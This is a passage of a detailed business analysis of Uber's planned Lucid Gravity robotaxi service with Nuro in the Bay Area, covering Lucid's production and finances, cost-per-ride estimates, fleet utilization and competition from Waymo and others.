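A robotaxi has no driver to buy, charge, clean and store the car, so someone else has to. The contract allows Uber to do this itself or designate "fleet operators", companies that buy the cars and offer rides to Uber's customers. Kothari's November report does not name an operator for the Bay Area, and it is unclear how many of the first cars Uber will own.

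Uber has a good case for buying some of the cars. Lucid had little reason to develop a special version of the Gravity without a guaranteed order. Lenders don't yet know how long a robotaxi lasts, what it earns or what a used one sells for, so they would charge a lot to finance the first few hundred. If Uber runs those cars and they make money, it can show lenders and fleet operators the results and let them buy the rest. Owning cars also protects Uber if a partner leaves, as Waymo plans to do in Austin and Atlanta.

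Uber's shareholders have reasons to object, however. If 10,000 Gravitys cost $1 billion and last five years, they lose $200 million in value each year, whether or not anyone rides in them. They could become outdated sooner. The cars in the November tests already had newer hardware than the earlier test cars, and by late 2028 Lucid hopes to be building a robotaxi that may cost a third less. An old robotaxi is also harder to sell than an ordinary used car, since few people want an SUV with a sensor module on its roof.

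Repairs could be another large cost. Lucid's standard warranty covers most of the car for four years or 50,000 miles, and the battery and motors for eight years or 100,000 miles. A private owner might take four years to drive 50,000 miles, but a robotaxi driving 200 miles a day would do it in 250 days and reach 100,000 miles in 500. The contract modifies the standard terms for robotaxis, but Lucid redacted two pages of changes, so the fleet's coverage may be much better or much worse.

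The orders also fit poorly with Khosrowshahi's own prediction that self-driving systems will become commodities. If he is right, robotaxis should become cheaper and more suppliers should offer them, which is a reason to wait rather than commit to 35,000 cars from one manufacturer. Uber could answer that waiting would let Waymo win over its riders. That is a strong argument for a few hundred cars in the Bay Area, but a much weaker one for ten thousand before anyone knows how much each car earns.

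### From the assembly line to the street

Lucid installs Nuro's hardware while it builds the car, so a second workshop doesn't have to remove trim and panels from finished cars to add sensors and wiring. Lucid can also inspect the whole car before it leaves the factory. But production then depends on more suppliers, and a missing lidar can delay a robotaxi.

A production car should reach the service roughly as follows. Uber or a fleet operator forecasts how many cars it needs and orders them. Lucid buys the parts, builds the car, certifies that it meets federal safety standards as a vehicle, and delivers it where the buyer chooses. Nuro's driving software is installed after delivery, and Nuro sends later updates wirelessly. Lucid provides the access needed for these updates but does not test or install them, and accepts no liability for defects in them.

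Under this division, Lucid makes no decisions about driving, but some problems will not clearly be Lucid's or Nuro's. Suppose the Gravity keeps stopping half a meter too far forward at the curb, even though Nuro's commands look correct and the brakes pass every test with the driving system disconnected. The contract calls this kind of problem an "interoperability issue". Engineers look for the cause, and the companies divide the responsibility for fixing it in proportion to their fault. This process is fair but could be slow, and the affected cars may be unable to carry passengers in the meantime.

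Only Lucid can decide whether to recall the robotaxis, and it must pay for the repairs. Because the fleet has only one model, a fault in the Gravity could take every Bay Area robotaxi off the road, whereas a fault in one kind of car used by Uber's human drivers affects a small part of its network. Early in 2026, a problem with a supplier's second-row seats held up Gravity deliveries for 29 days, according to Lambert (2026), in *Lucid (LCID) Q3 deliveries drop 7% as it slashes production by 38%*.

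It is unclear whether series production of the robotaxi has begun. The first contract set a target of late 2026, and Lucid repeated in January that it expected to start during the year. Neither Kothari's report on the driverless tests nor the October articles by Lambert and Dnistran mention any cars from series production. The contract requires Lucid to make "all commercially reasonable efforts" to meet the date, so a short delay would not automatically breach it. Uber's purchase deadlines run from the start of production, so a delay would push them back.

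The launch needs few cars. Lucid built an average of 32 vehicles a day in the third quarter, so 100 robotaxis would take about three days of its total output. Once the line is ready, finishing the software and getting the permits will probably take longer than building the first fleet.

### Can Lucid build enough?

Lucid built 2,954 vehicles in the third quarter of 2026, its lowest total since early 2025. At that rate, building 35,000 cars would take its entire output for almost three years. In June, Lucid laid off 18% of its staff and cut one of two shifts at Casa Grande. It also withdrew its target of building 25,000 to 27,000 vehicles in 2026.

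Lucid's reply is that it cut production on purpose, to match demand and sell the cars it already had. The quarterly figures, reported by both Lambert and Dnistran, support this:

| Quarter of 2026 | Built | Delivered | Built minus delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,500 | 3,093 | +2,407 |
| Second | 4,774 | 3,953 | +821 |
| Third | 2,954 | 3,806 | −852 |

At the end of September, Lucid had still built 2,376 more vehicles during the year than it had delivered. Building at the first quarter's pace would have tied up cash in unsold cars. Lucid cut output to match demand, but that demand may be weak, since third-quarter deliveries were 7% lower than a year earlier.

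According to Lambert, Lucid now counts vehicles that it ships to Saudi Arabia for final assembly, but it left more than 1,000 of them out of its production figure for the third quarter of 2025. This affects some comparisons with 2025. Dnistran reports that Lucid built nearly 33% more cars in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, but adding just 1,000 cars to the 2025 total reduces that growth to about 21%. With the same adjustment, third-quarter production fell by about 40% from a year earlier, rather than the 24% calculated from the published totals.

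The cut leaves the Casa Grande factory with spare capacity that Lucid could use for Uber's cars. The factory built 5,500 vehicles in the first quarter, many more than it makes now. Uber also won't need all 35,000 cars at once. If it spread its 10,000 Gravitys evenly over six years, it would need about 417 a quarter, or 14% of Lucid's third-quarter output. The first period may be much shorter than six years, but even over two years Uber would need 1,250 a quarter, or 42%. Lucid could build those by restoring some of the shift it dropped, although it would have to hire and train people first.

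Lucid would also have to build an average of 1,042 midsize cars a quarter. It expects to open its larger Saudi factory early in 2027, and the first contract allows it to build robotaxis there, though importing them into the United States could add tariffs. Lucid's low output is therefore not good evidence that it cannot build Uber's cars, and its finances are a much bigger worry.

### How long Lucid's money will last

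Lucid is far from supporting itself. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $350 million and lost $2.74 per share, or $2.30 after adjustments, according to 24/7 Wall St. It also used $1.04 billion more cash than it took in, according to *Lucid Cuts Its Cash Consumption by 30%* (2026) in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. That is about $273,000 for every vehicle it delivered, but the figure includes investment in future models and factories, so Lucid did not lose that much on each sale.

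In its results, Lucid (2026) emphasized that it used 30% less cash than in the previous quarter. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that the company had achieved $800 million of the $1.4 billion in cash improvements it wanted for the year. Silvio Napoli, who became chief executive in April, has one quarter to achieve the remaining $600 million.

Lucid depends on money from the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's state investment fund. Through an affiliate, the fund owns most of Lucid and lends to it. The affiliate raised its loan facility from $750 million to about $2 billion in November 2025, and to about $2.5 billion in April 2026, when it also dropped a requirement that Lucid keep a minimum amount of cash available. In November 2026 the fund added $1.75 billion, which should bring the facility to about $4.25 billion. Under the April terms, Lucid must repay the loan by August 2029.

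With the latest increase, Lucid says it has $3.75 billion in cash and available credit, up from about $2 billion at the end of September, and expects it to last into the fourth quarter of 2027. At the third quarter's rate of spending, the money would run out in late August 2027, so the forecast depends on Lucid continuing to cut its cash use, by at least a further 10% or so, while paying to launch a new model and open a factory.

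Lucid's earlier forecast is a reason for caution. In November 2025 it expected its money to last through the first half of 2027, according to Electrek. It has since arranged at least another $3 billion: $1.2 billion in April from the Saudi affiliate's purchase of preferred shares, Uber's investment and the separate loan increase, plus the $1.75 billion in November.

The three April amounts were $550 million, $200 million and $500 million, for a total of $1.25 billion before rounding. The money has moved the date by only three to six months.

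The fund has strong reasons to keep financing Lucid, because the Saudi factory is about to open and the fund would lose a great deal if Lucid collapsed. But Uber has no say in the fund's decision.

Lucid's midsize car, which is supposed to bring in many more buyers, has been delayed. In November 2025 Lucid planned to start production in late 2026. It now plans to launch the car in the second half of 2027 and will announce exact dates in the first quarter of that year. In April 2026 Lucid set a target of late 2028 for the robotaxi version, and it is unclear whether the delay to the ordinary car will affect that target. Even if the robotaxi is on time, Lucid's present funding would run out about a year before the first of Uber's 25,000 midsize robotaxis left the factory.

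## What a ride costs and how busy the cars must be

A robotaxi loses value, needs insurance and takes up a depot space whether or not anyone rides in it, so the cost of a ride depends heavily on how many trips each car completes in a day. Uber uses the average, trips per vehicle per day, as its main measure of how busy a fleet is. The companies have not published a cost per ride for the Gravity, so any estimate has to combine other people's figures with assumptions.

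### Spreading the price of the car

The robotaxi's price is undisclosed, but on Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Khosrowshahi told investors that Lucid's car could cost around $70,000 to $80,000, less than the passenger Gravity's starting price of $81,750. It is unclear whether this estimate includes Nuro's sensors and computer, or whether he meant the Gravity, the cheaper midsize model or an average of the two.

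Suppose instead that a fully equipped car costs $120,000, works every day for five years and is then worth nothing. That price is cautious, about $20,000 more than the Financial Times' estimate implies. Over 1,825 days, at 25 trips a day, the car costs 120,000 ÷ (1,825 × 25), or $2.63 a ride. At 12 trips a day, it costs $5.48. The gap between 12 and 25 is realistic, since Uber estimates that robotaxis in Los Angeles complete about half as many trips a day as those in San Francisco.

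| Price of the car | Years in service | Cost per ride at 25 trips a day | Cost per ride at 12 trips a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75,000 | 5 | $1.64 | $3.42 |
| $100,000 | 5 | $2.19 | $4.57 |
| $120,000 | 5 | $2.63 | $5.48 |
| $150,000 | 5 | $3.29 | $6.85 |
| $120,000 | 3 | $4.38 | $9.13 |

The $150,000 row uses roughly the price that Waymo's older Jaguar robotaxi is believed to cost, according to itcanthink in *The First Mass-Produced Robotaxi Is Here*. A busy $150,000 car costs slightly less per ride than a less busy $75,000 one.

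The comparison somewhat understates the busier car's cost per ride, because that car also wears out faster. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, analyzed the reports that Waymo filed with the CPUC from August 2023 through December 2025. They cover 13.8 million trips and 86.3 million miles, including miles without a passenger, or about 6.3 miles per trip. At that rate, a car doing 25 trips a day covers 287,000 miles in five years. If it lasted only 200,000 miles, it would need replacing after about three and a half years, and the cost would rise from $2.63 to $3.78 a ride. A car doing 12 trips a day would cover only 138,000 miles in five years, so its cost per ride would not change.

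### Adding the other costs

The car is probably the largest single cost, but the other costs together come to more. The website Live in the Future, which estimates the yearly cost of a robotaxi for different companies, puts insurance at $8,000 and maintenance of Waymo's newer car at $4,000. At the site's assumed 120 miles a day, maintenance works out to about 9 cents a mile.

Its estimate for remote assistance, $1,867 a year per car, is almost certainly too low. Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time for 3,000 cars, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. Paying 70 people $80,000 each and dividing by 3,000 cars gives $1,867. But filling one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. That raises the cost to about $7,840 per car, though Waymo may pay some agents much less than $80,000.

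A small fleet will cost more per car because it still needs several agents on duty at all hours. At the same wage, five agents on duty for 100 cars would cost $16,800 per car per year.

Live in the Future allows $5,000 a year for operations and cleaning. That is less than $14 a day, which in the Bay Area might pay for half an hour of labor but not for parking as well. Assuming $30 a day seems safer. Khosrowshahi said on Uber's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that Uber has already set up a network of fleet companies to clean and recharge robotaxis, but he gave no price for the work.

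Charging costs 10 cents a mile if the car travels 3 miles per kilowatt-hour and electricity costs 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The figure for Nuro's license fee, also 10 cents a mile, is only a placeholder.

Uber's share of a robotaxi fare is also unknown. In the third quarter of 2026, Uber had revenue of $14.8 billion on gross bookings of $59.8 billion, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). Gross bookings are the total value of transactions on Uber's platform, so Uber's revenue was about 25% of what customers paid. That percentage is only a rough guide because it includes food delivery and covers many countries. If Uber owns the cars, its share will pass from one part of the company to another.

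| Cost | Assumption | At 25 trips a day | At 12 trips a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | $120,000 over five years | $2.63 | $5.48 |
| Insurance | $8,000 a year | $0.88 | $1.83 |
| Remote assistance | $7,840 a year | $0.86 | $1.79 |
| Cleaning and depot | $30 a day | $1.20 | $2.50 |
| Nuro's license | 10 cents a mile | $0.63 | $0.63 |
| Charging | 10 cents a mile | $0.63 | $0.63 |
| Maintenance | 10 cents a mile | $0.63 | $0.63 |
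| Cost before Uber's share | | $7.46 | $13.49 |
| Uber's share | 25% of the fare | $2.49 | $4.50 |
| Fare needed to break even | | $9.95 | $17.99 |

The first four costs come to about $139 a day, regardless of how many people ride. The total leaves out tolls, management and interest. Borrowing at 8% would add about 53 cents a ride at 25 trips a day and $1.10 at 12.

These numbers could easily be wrong by a third. Live in the Future's yearly costs for Waymo's newer car add up to about $1.04 per mile, but another article on the site, *A Car With No Steering Wheel Will Start Charging Passengers Monday*, gives $0.64. The table above works out at $1.18 per mile for the busy car, before Uber's share.

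Under almost any assumptions, the service cannot make money with a safety operator on board. An operator paid $30 an hour for 16 hours a day would add $19.20 to the cost of each ride if the car made 25 trips a day.

### What riders pay now

Obi (2026), an app that compares ride-hailing prices, collected data on 94,348 rides in the San Francisco Bay Area between 27 November 2025 and 1 January 2026. It is the best independent evidence on fares and waiting times there. SoftwareSeni, a software company's blog, lists the average fares:

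| Service | Average fare | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 | 5.7 minutes |
| Uber | $17.47 | 3.2 minutes |
| Lyft | $15.47 | 5.1 minutes |
| Tesla | $8.17 | 15.3 minutes |

Under the assumptions above, a Gravity would break even at between 12 and 13 trips a day if it earned Uber's average fare, or about 11 if it earned Waymo's. At 25 trips a day, its owner could charge much less than Uber does now and still cover costs. That fits the view in Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) that high utilization and lower labor costs could eventually make robotaxis the cheapest option.

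But if competition pushed fares down to Tesla's level, the Gravity would need about 33 trips a day. Tesla's fare probably does not cover its costs, since its Bay Area cars still carried a human safety driver and riders had to wait a long time for one. However, a company can keep prices that low for as long as it is willing to lose money. Zoox was still offering free rides in San Francisco in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026).

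In February 2026 Uber told investors that robotaxi fares were generally at least 15% above those of UberX, its standard service, in San Francisco and about 20% below them in Los Angeles. Obi's averages put Waymo 12.7% above Uber in the Bay Area, which is close enough to support the San Francisco figure. At those averages, a rider who tips an Uber driver 13% pays about the same as for a Waymo.

Waymo once charged 30% to 40% more than Uber and Lyft, but the gap has narrowed and nearly disappears on longer trips, according to Sherwood News. Waymo cut its prices, and the other two raised theirs. Uber therefore cannot count on riders paying extra for a driverless car, though some may pay extra for the Gravity because it is a roomy new SUV.

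Uber is also working to make its ordinary rides cheaper. California has lowered the insurance Uber must carry against uninsured and underinsured drivers from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per accident. Uber expected this and other changes to save it hundreds of millions of dollars, and planned to pass the savings on through lower fares. Lower fares would help Uber as a whole but make it harder for the Gravity to compete with ordinary rides in the same app.

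Neither Kothari nor Uber's August call gives a planned fare for the Gravity. The first public rides may have to be free if Nuro does not yet have the permits to charge fares.

### What range and fast charging save

The passenger Gravity can travel up to 450 miles on a full battery, and a 400-kilowatt charger can add 200 miles in as little as 11 minutes. Kothari suggests that this could let the robotaxi earn fares for longer. A car doing 25 trips of 6.3 miles a day covers about 158 miles, so a full battery would last nearly three days. Lucid has not said how much the robotaxi's extra weight reduces its range. Even if the weight, sensors and computer cut the range to 300 miles, the car could work all day and charge at night.

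At its advertised charging speed, the Gravity takes about 9 minutes to replace 158 miles of range. A car that adds 200 miles in 40 minutes would take 32 minutes, so the Gravity would save 23 minutes a day. A car that completes 25 trips in 16 hours starts one every 38 minutes, so the time saved is enough for about 0.6 of a trip. At Uber's average fare, and after subtracting Uber's share and the costs per mile, the extra time would add about $7 a day, or $12,000 over five years.

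The owner would get that money only if the car would otherwise have been charging when people wanted rides. Few people want rides at four in the morning, so the owner loses almost no fares by using a slow charger then. Long range may therefore be more useful than fast charging, because it lets the car wait to charge until demand is low.

Fast charging reduces the equipment a depot needs. A hundred Gravitys would need about 14 hours of charger time a day, compared with 53 hours for the slower-charging cars. In practice the saving will be smaller, because a battery charges at its top speed only when it is fairly empty, and staff still have to move cars and plug them in.

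### Uber's case for a hybrid network

Demand for rides varies widely through the week. According to Uber, a typical Monday in Austin has about 45% of Saturday's demand, and the quietest times of day have only about 5% of the demand at the week's peak.

Suppose riders in one area request 1,000 trips on Saturday and 450 on Monday. To serve everyone on Saturday with robotaxis, a company needs 40 cars making 25 trips each. On Monday each car makes about 11 trips, and the price of the car alone comes to $5.84 a ride. In a hybrid network, Uber could run 18 robotaxis and keep them all at 25 trips on both days. Human drivers would take the other 550 trips on Saturday, and Uber would not have to pay them on Monday, when it didn't need them.

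Uber says this is already happening with Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta. In February 2026 it estimated that each car there made about 30% more trips a day than robotaxis in other major markets, and more than twice as many as those in Los Angeles. It also estimated that riders waited about 25% less for a robotaxi. In August Khosrowshahi said that cars on Uber's network often complete "mid to high 20s, low 30s" trips a day.

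If the Gravity made 28 trips, its break-even fare would fall to about $9.15, which is 80 cents less than at 25 trips. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding very low trip counts, since going from 12 trips to 25 cuts the break-even fare by $8.

### Testing the argument

The logic is sound, but Uber's evidence for the size of the advantage is weaker than it looks. Uber produced all the estimates itself and does not explain how it counted other companies' cars and trips. The August statement includes the word "often", so the high 20s may not be an average.

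Judging by Uber's February figures, its advantage over San Francisco, the market that matters most for the Gravity, may be small. If robotaxis in Los Angeles complete half as many trips as those in San Francisco, "more than twice" the Los Angeles figure means only "more than" the San Francisco one. Waymo's San Francisco service has no human drivers to cover peak demand. Uber could fairly reply that matching San Francisco's numbers in Austin is an achievement, given how well San Francisco suits robotaxis. But including Los Angeles raises Uber's 30% average a lot.

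A first-party service can also become busier as it grows. Abdelhalim found that Waymo's cars in California waited about 18 minutes between trips at the end of 2025, compared with an average of 28.6 minutes since paid service began. The distance they drove without a passenger fell from 5.1 to 2.8 miles per trip. With more cars spread around a city, the nearest one is usually closer to the next rider.

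Waymo was giving 500,000 rides a week by April 2026, according to Sacra's *Robotaxi Profitability Hinges on Utilization*. With the 3,000 cars it had in February, that is about 24 trips per car per day, close to the bottom of Uber's range. The true figure is probably lower, because Waymo may have added cars between February and April, and the total appears to include rides it provides through Uber.

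The share of Waymo's California miles driven with a passenger rose from 36% in the first month to between 55% and 57% by mid-2025, then stopped rising. A Hunter College report covered by Streetsblog NYC (2026) found that Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 miles empty for every mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for Uber and Lyft cars in New York. New York is so dense that the comparison is a poor test of whether human drivers drive fewer empty miles. Abdelhalim cites an earlier estimate that more than 40% of ordinary ride-hailing miles are empty, which is not much better than Waymo's share.

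Waiting times offer better independent support for Uber's argument. Obi found that people waited 5.7 minutes on average for a Waymo, up from 4.3 minutes the previous spring. Sherwood News reported that Waymo's off-peak waits fell over the same period and were often comparable to Uber's and Lyft's. If the average rose while off-peak waits fell, either peak waits must have grown considerably or many more people must have been riding at peak times. Either would fit Uber's claim that robotaxi companies with a fixed number of cars lose customers when demand is highest.

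Uber said average waits for robotaxis in San Francisco were at least 25% longer than its own in the last quarter of 2025. In Obi's data the gap was about 80%, but that sample is not typical because it ran from Thanksgiving to New Year's Day and included a large blackout in the city, which could have lengthened waits for robotaxis in particular.

A company with its own app could respond by buying more cars. It does not need every car to be busy on Monday, so it might reasonably accept fewer trips per car on average in exchange for more customers on Saturday. On the assumptions above, another car pays for itself at about 12 or 13 trips a day at Uber's average fare if Uber takes 25%, but at only about 9 if the company keeps the whole fare. A hybrid network therefore has to make a car substantially busier before the owner is better off joining it, unless attracting customers directly is expensive.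 It may well be, since Uber says that promotional spending by robotaxi companies in San Francisco rose steadily during 2025.

Trips per day are also an incomplete measure of income. A car can earn less from 28 short trips than from 20 long ones, and a network that chooses which requests go to robotaxis can raise their trip count by sending them the short trips. Uber does not publish revenue or passenger miles per robotaxi, either of which would be more useful.

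### Will the Gravity be as busy?

Uber's results in Austin and Atlanta show how its app performs with Waymo's cars. The Gravity will use the same app, but its software may drive more slowly than Waymo's, avoid more routes or need help more often. Khosrowshahi acknowledged in August that robotaxis are still somewhat slower than human drivers, and every extra minute on a trip delays the next one.

The first service area could matter even more, especially if it is limited to the suburbs and surface streets of the current tests. If each trip there took an hour, including the empty drive to the next pick-up, a car working 16 hours could make at most 16 trips, regardless of demand. It would probably also cover more miles per trip. Longer trips bring higher fares, so 16 might be enough, but Uber's figures from denser places would be a poor guide.

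Uber will find it easier to keep a small fleet busy than a large one. If riders in an area request 1,000 trips in the busiest hour of the week, they request about 50 in the quietest. At two trips an hour per car, 25 robotaxis could handle the quiet hour, and a larger fleet would be partly idle. Uber says its numbers in Austin and Atlanta held steady as it added hundreds of cars and expanded the service areas, which is encouraging. But it expected only about 700 driverless cars across its platform by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 by 2027. Its commitments cover about 120,000 vehicles over several years, and nobody has yet tested a hybrid network in which robotaxis provide a large share of the rides.

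Such a network would also need enough human drivers to stay. In the example with 18 robotaxis, drivers have 550 trips on Saturday and none on Monday, which is a poor living for a full-time driver. Uber reported that driver numbers and hourly earnings rose in Austin and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to data from the company Gridwise reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). If many drivers leave, Uber will have to pay the rest more at busy times or let riders wait as Waymo does.

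### When robotaxis stop

In its February remarks, Uber argues that human drivers also keep the service running when robotaxis cannot. It says that during a blackout in San Francisco shortly before Christmas 2025, it quickly brought out more drivers, who picked up stranded customers. In late January 2026, winter storms led its partners to ask for their robotaxis to be taken off the network in Austin, Atlanta and Dallas. Uber says it did so "without any noticeable impact on the customer experience".

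The blackout showed that human drivers could keep working when traffic lights failed, but it did not test a hybrid network because Uber had no robotaxis in San Francisco at the time. The storms were a better test, since Uber had to replace robotaxis with drivers. But it had only hundreds of robotaxis to replace, and drivers could absorb their trips much more easily than the trips of thousands. Uber did not publish fares, waiting times or unfilled requests for either event, so it is unclear how well riders were served.

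If a storm grounded the cars, Uber would keep its share of the rides that human drivers took over, but a fleet operator that owned the cars would get nothing from them unless its contract with Uber said otherwise. Each grounded Gravity would still cost about $139 a day on the assumptions above, so a three-day storm would cost an operator with 100 cars nearly $42,000 before counting lost fares.

### How long Uber expects to lose money

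Khosrowshahi told investors in November 2025 that robotaxis were not profitable and that he did not expect them to be "for a few years". He compared them with earlier Uber products, such as motorcycle taxis and shared rides, which lost money while the company added enough vehicles to offer a reliable service. He said profits from more expensive services, such as business travel and Uber Black, would cover the losses.

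The comparison is imperfect, because Uber did not have to buy the motorcycles. By August 2026 Uber was planning to invest about $10 billion in self-driving over several years, partly in software companies and partly in cars, depots and other equipment. Its finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said the spending would affect profits and that Uber would disclose the size of the effect when it was closer to large-scale deployment.

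Even if the break-even fare is about $10, the service could lose money for a few years, because a new fleet will have few of the advantages that estimate depends on. At launch the Gravity will probably serve a small area, need more remote staff per car and complete fewer trips. Suppose 100 cars each complete 8 trips a day at Uber's average fare, with five remote agents on duty. Each car would bring in about $105 a day after Uber's share and cost about $179 to run, so the fleet would lose roughly $2.7 million a year. Uber could easily afford that. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each still completing 8 trips a day, would lose about $180 million a year, even if its remote staffing per car fell to Waymo's level.

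## Rivals, drivers and the places served

Uber will enter a region where other companies already offer robotaxi rides to the public. Waymo is by far the largest operator. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the Bay Area in September 2026.

| Company | Bay Area service area | Size | Human driver or operator | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
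| Waymo | More than 330 square miles in May 2026, since expanded | More than 1,200 cars | No | Yes |
| Zoox | Parts of San Francisco | About 3,900 driverless trips a week, April to June 2026 | No | None as of September 2026 |
| Tesla | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Uber, Lucid and Nuro | Driverless tests in four cities | More than 100 test cars | Not in the driverless tests | No public rides yet |

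Waymo's Bay Area service area covered about 260 square miles in November 2025, when the company added freeway trips and San José's airport (KQED, *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*). The following May, Waymo added Campbell, Cupertino and two San José neighborhoods, bringing the total to more than 330 square miles (Miami Herald, *Waymo expands driverless service deeper into South Bay*, 2026). In late October, it announced nearly 250 more square miles across five markets, including the Bay Area (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

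Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Nearly all were probably in the Bay Area and Los Angeles, where Bloomberg puts the fleet at more than 900 cars. The Bay Area had about 204,000 rides a week if cars in both regions were equally busy, or about 260,000 if those in Los Angeles were half as busy, as Uber estimates. A hundred Gravitys each completing 8 trips a day would provide 5,600 rides a week, or between 2% and 3% of Waymo's Bay Area total.

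Zoox is closer to the size Uber can hope for at first. In March 2026, Zoox said it would expand its San Francisco pilot, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

Kothari lists Tesla among the companies offering truly driverless paid rides in the United States. Tesla does offer them in other states, but its Bay Area service is not driverless. Tesla had not applied for a California driverless testing permit by the spring, when Nuro received one for the Gravity.

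### Waymo's difficult November

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars had driven into construction zones. The agency called the problem "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market. It had already suspended them for at least six weeks earlier in the year over the same kind of problem (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). Later in November, Waymo filed safety recalls covering 4,488 cars, and storms interrupted its Bay Area service from the 23rd to the 25th, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch.

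For now, neither Waymo nor a driverless Gravity can take someone from Sunnyvale to San Francisco by freeway, but Uber's app can send a human driver to make the trip. That gives a hybrid network an advantage, though Waymo could regain its freeway permission before Uber launches.

The Gravity's permit allows only light rain, so storms will sometimes stop it too.

### Four cities that Waymo already serves

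Waymo already operated in all four cities where Nuro began driverless testing. It opened to some riders in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and parts of Sunnyvale in March 2025. By November, it covered the entire Peninsula south of San Francisco, according to AP's *Waymo Is Officially Hitting the Highway* (2025).

The four cities have about 340,000 residents on 65 square miles of land, about a fifth of the area Waymo served in May. Their density is roughly 5,000 people per square mile, compared with more than 18,000 in San Francisco. If Uber launched only there, a Gravity could take someone from a Mountain View office to a Palo Alto restaurant. A Waymo could also take them on to San Francisco or San José, though the trip would be slow without freeways.

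The partners plan to add more Bay Area cities in 2027, but Kothari does not name them. San José would be the obvious choice because it has nearly a million people and lies in Santa Clara County, where Nuro is already allowed to test without an operator. San Francisco would bring Uber denser demand, but Nuro would first need the DMV to extend its permit to the city.

### Partner in Austin, rival in San Francisco

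Waymo's cars should be available on both its own app and Uber's in Austin and Atlanta for about four months, starting when Waymo opens its app there in January 2028. Waymo's contract with Uber runs until May 2028 (Huang, *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi role as app control battle intensifies*, 2026), and Uber plans to keep listing Waymo's cars until it ends (EconoTimes, *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028*, 2026).

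Waymo and Uber's three-year pilot in Phoenix ended this year, according to *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years* (Popa, 2026).

Waymo and Uber have also quarreled over quality. IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), summarizing a Financial Times report, describes Waymo's complaints about Uber's route planning and the cleanliness of the cars. Uber complained that it had too little control over where the cars went. After a group of Waymo cars got lost in Atlanta in May, people familiar with the dispute blamed Uber's routing. Uber wrote to Waymo about cars illegally passing school buses. These are one-sided accounts from unnamed people, so they are poor evidence of who was at fault. But the disputes concern jobs that Uber, Nuro and a fleet operator will also have to divide in the Bay Area.

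Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the experience on Uber a "crapshoot" because a rider there cannot count on getting a Waymo (Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026)). This unpredictability is a drawback of the hybrid network Uber favors, in which Uber keeps robotaxis busy by choosing which requests to send them. In February Uber said it would eventually let customers book a robotaxi directly. If it did so for the Gravity, riders who wanted a driverless car could get one, but they might wait longer, and Uber would have less freedom to match cars with requests.

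### Why Uber wants several suppliers

Khosrowshahi told investors in August that Waymo was a "very, very important partner" but that Uber did not want to depend on one company. Waymo's plans for 2028 show the risk of such dependence, because Uber has until May of that year to replace Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta or do without them. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 300 cars in Austin and more than 200 in Atlanta.

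By then it should have plenty of candidates. Uber has agreements with more than 25 companies in robotaxis, trucking and delivery, according to S&P Global Mobility. Those due in the Bay Area matter most for the Gravity:

- Cars running Nvidia's driving software should arrive in Los Angeles and the Bay Area in 2027, and in 28 cities worldwide by 2028.
- Rivian's robotaxi should follow in San Francisco and Miami, "perhaps" in 2028, as Khosrowshahi put it. Uber's initial order is for 10,000 of Rivian's R2 SUVs.

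Having several suppliers also protects Uber if one of them recalls its vehicles, has a permit suspended or goes bankrupt, and it improves Uber's bargaining position. Khosrowshahi said he wanted "a competitive playing field with attractive commercials", which means he wants suppliers to compete to offer Uber better terms.

Small fleets of several kinds of car are expensive to support, because each new kind needs its own spare parts, trained mechanics and instructions for police and firefighters. Uber's investments in software companies come with milestones, and Uber says they have helped its partners raise another $2.50 for every dollar it put in. But if most of those companies fail, Uber will have paid for a lot of technology it cannot use.

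Predictions of how soon all these cars will arrive can also be too optimistic. S&P Global Mobility writes that Uber intends to have 100,000 autonomous vehicles by 2027, but Uber told investors to expect a little over 2,000 driverless cars that year. The larger number probably refers to a longer-term goal. On 5 August, Khosrowshahi listed the Gravity's launch among those due in the rest of 2026, but it later slipped.

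### What this means for Nuro and Lucid

The Gravity robotaxi is exclusive to Uber, but Uber also plans to offer Nvidia-based robotaxis in the Bay Area. If those cars arrive on time, the Gravity will be the only robotaxi on Uber's app there for less than a year, and possibly for only a few months.

Nuro depends on Nvidia for the chips in its computer, but Nvidia also sells software that will compete with Nuro's. Uber would gain from having both systems, since it could send more requests to whichever drove better or cost less. Nuro would then have to show that its system was worth the license fee. Its main protection is launching early. If the Gravity is carrying paying passengers while other systems are still in testing, Uber will have good reason to keep adding Gravitys.

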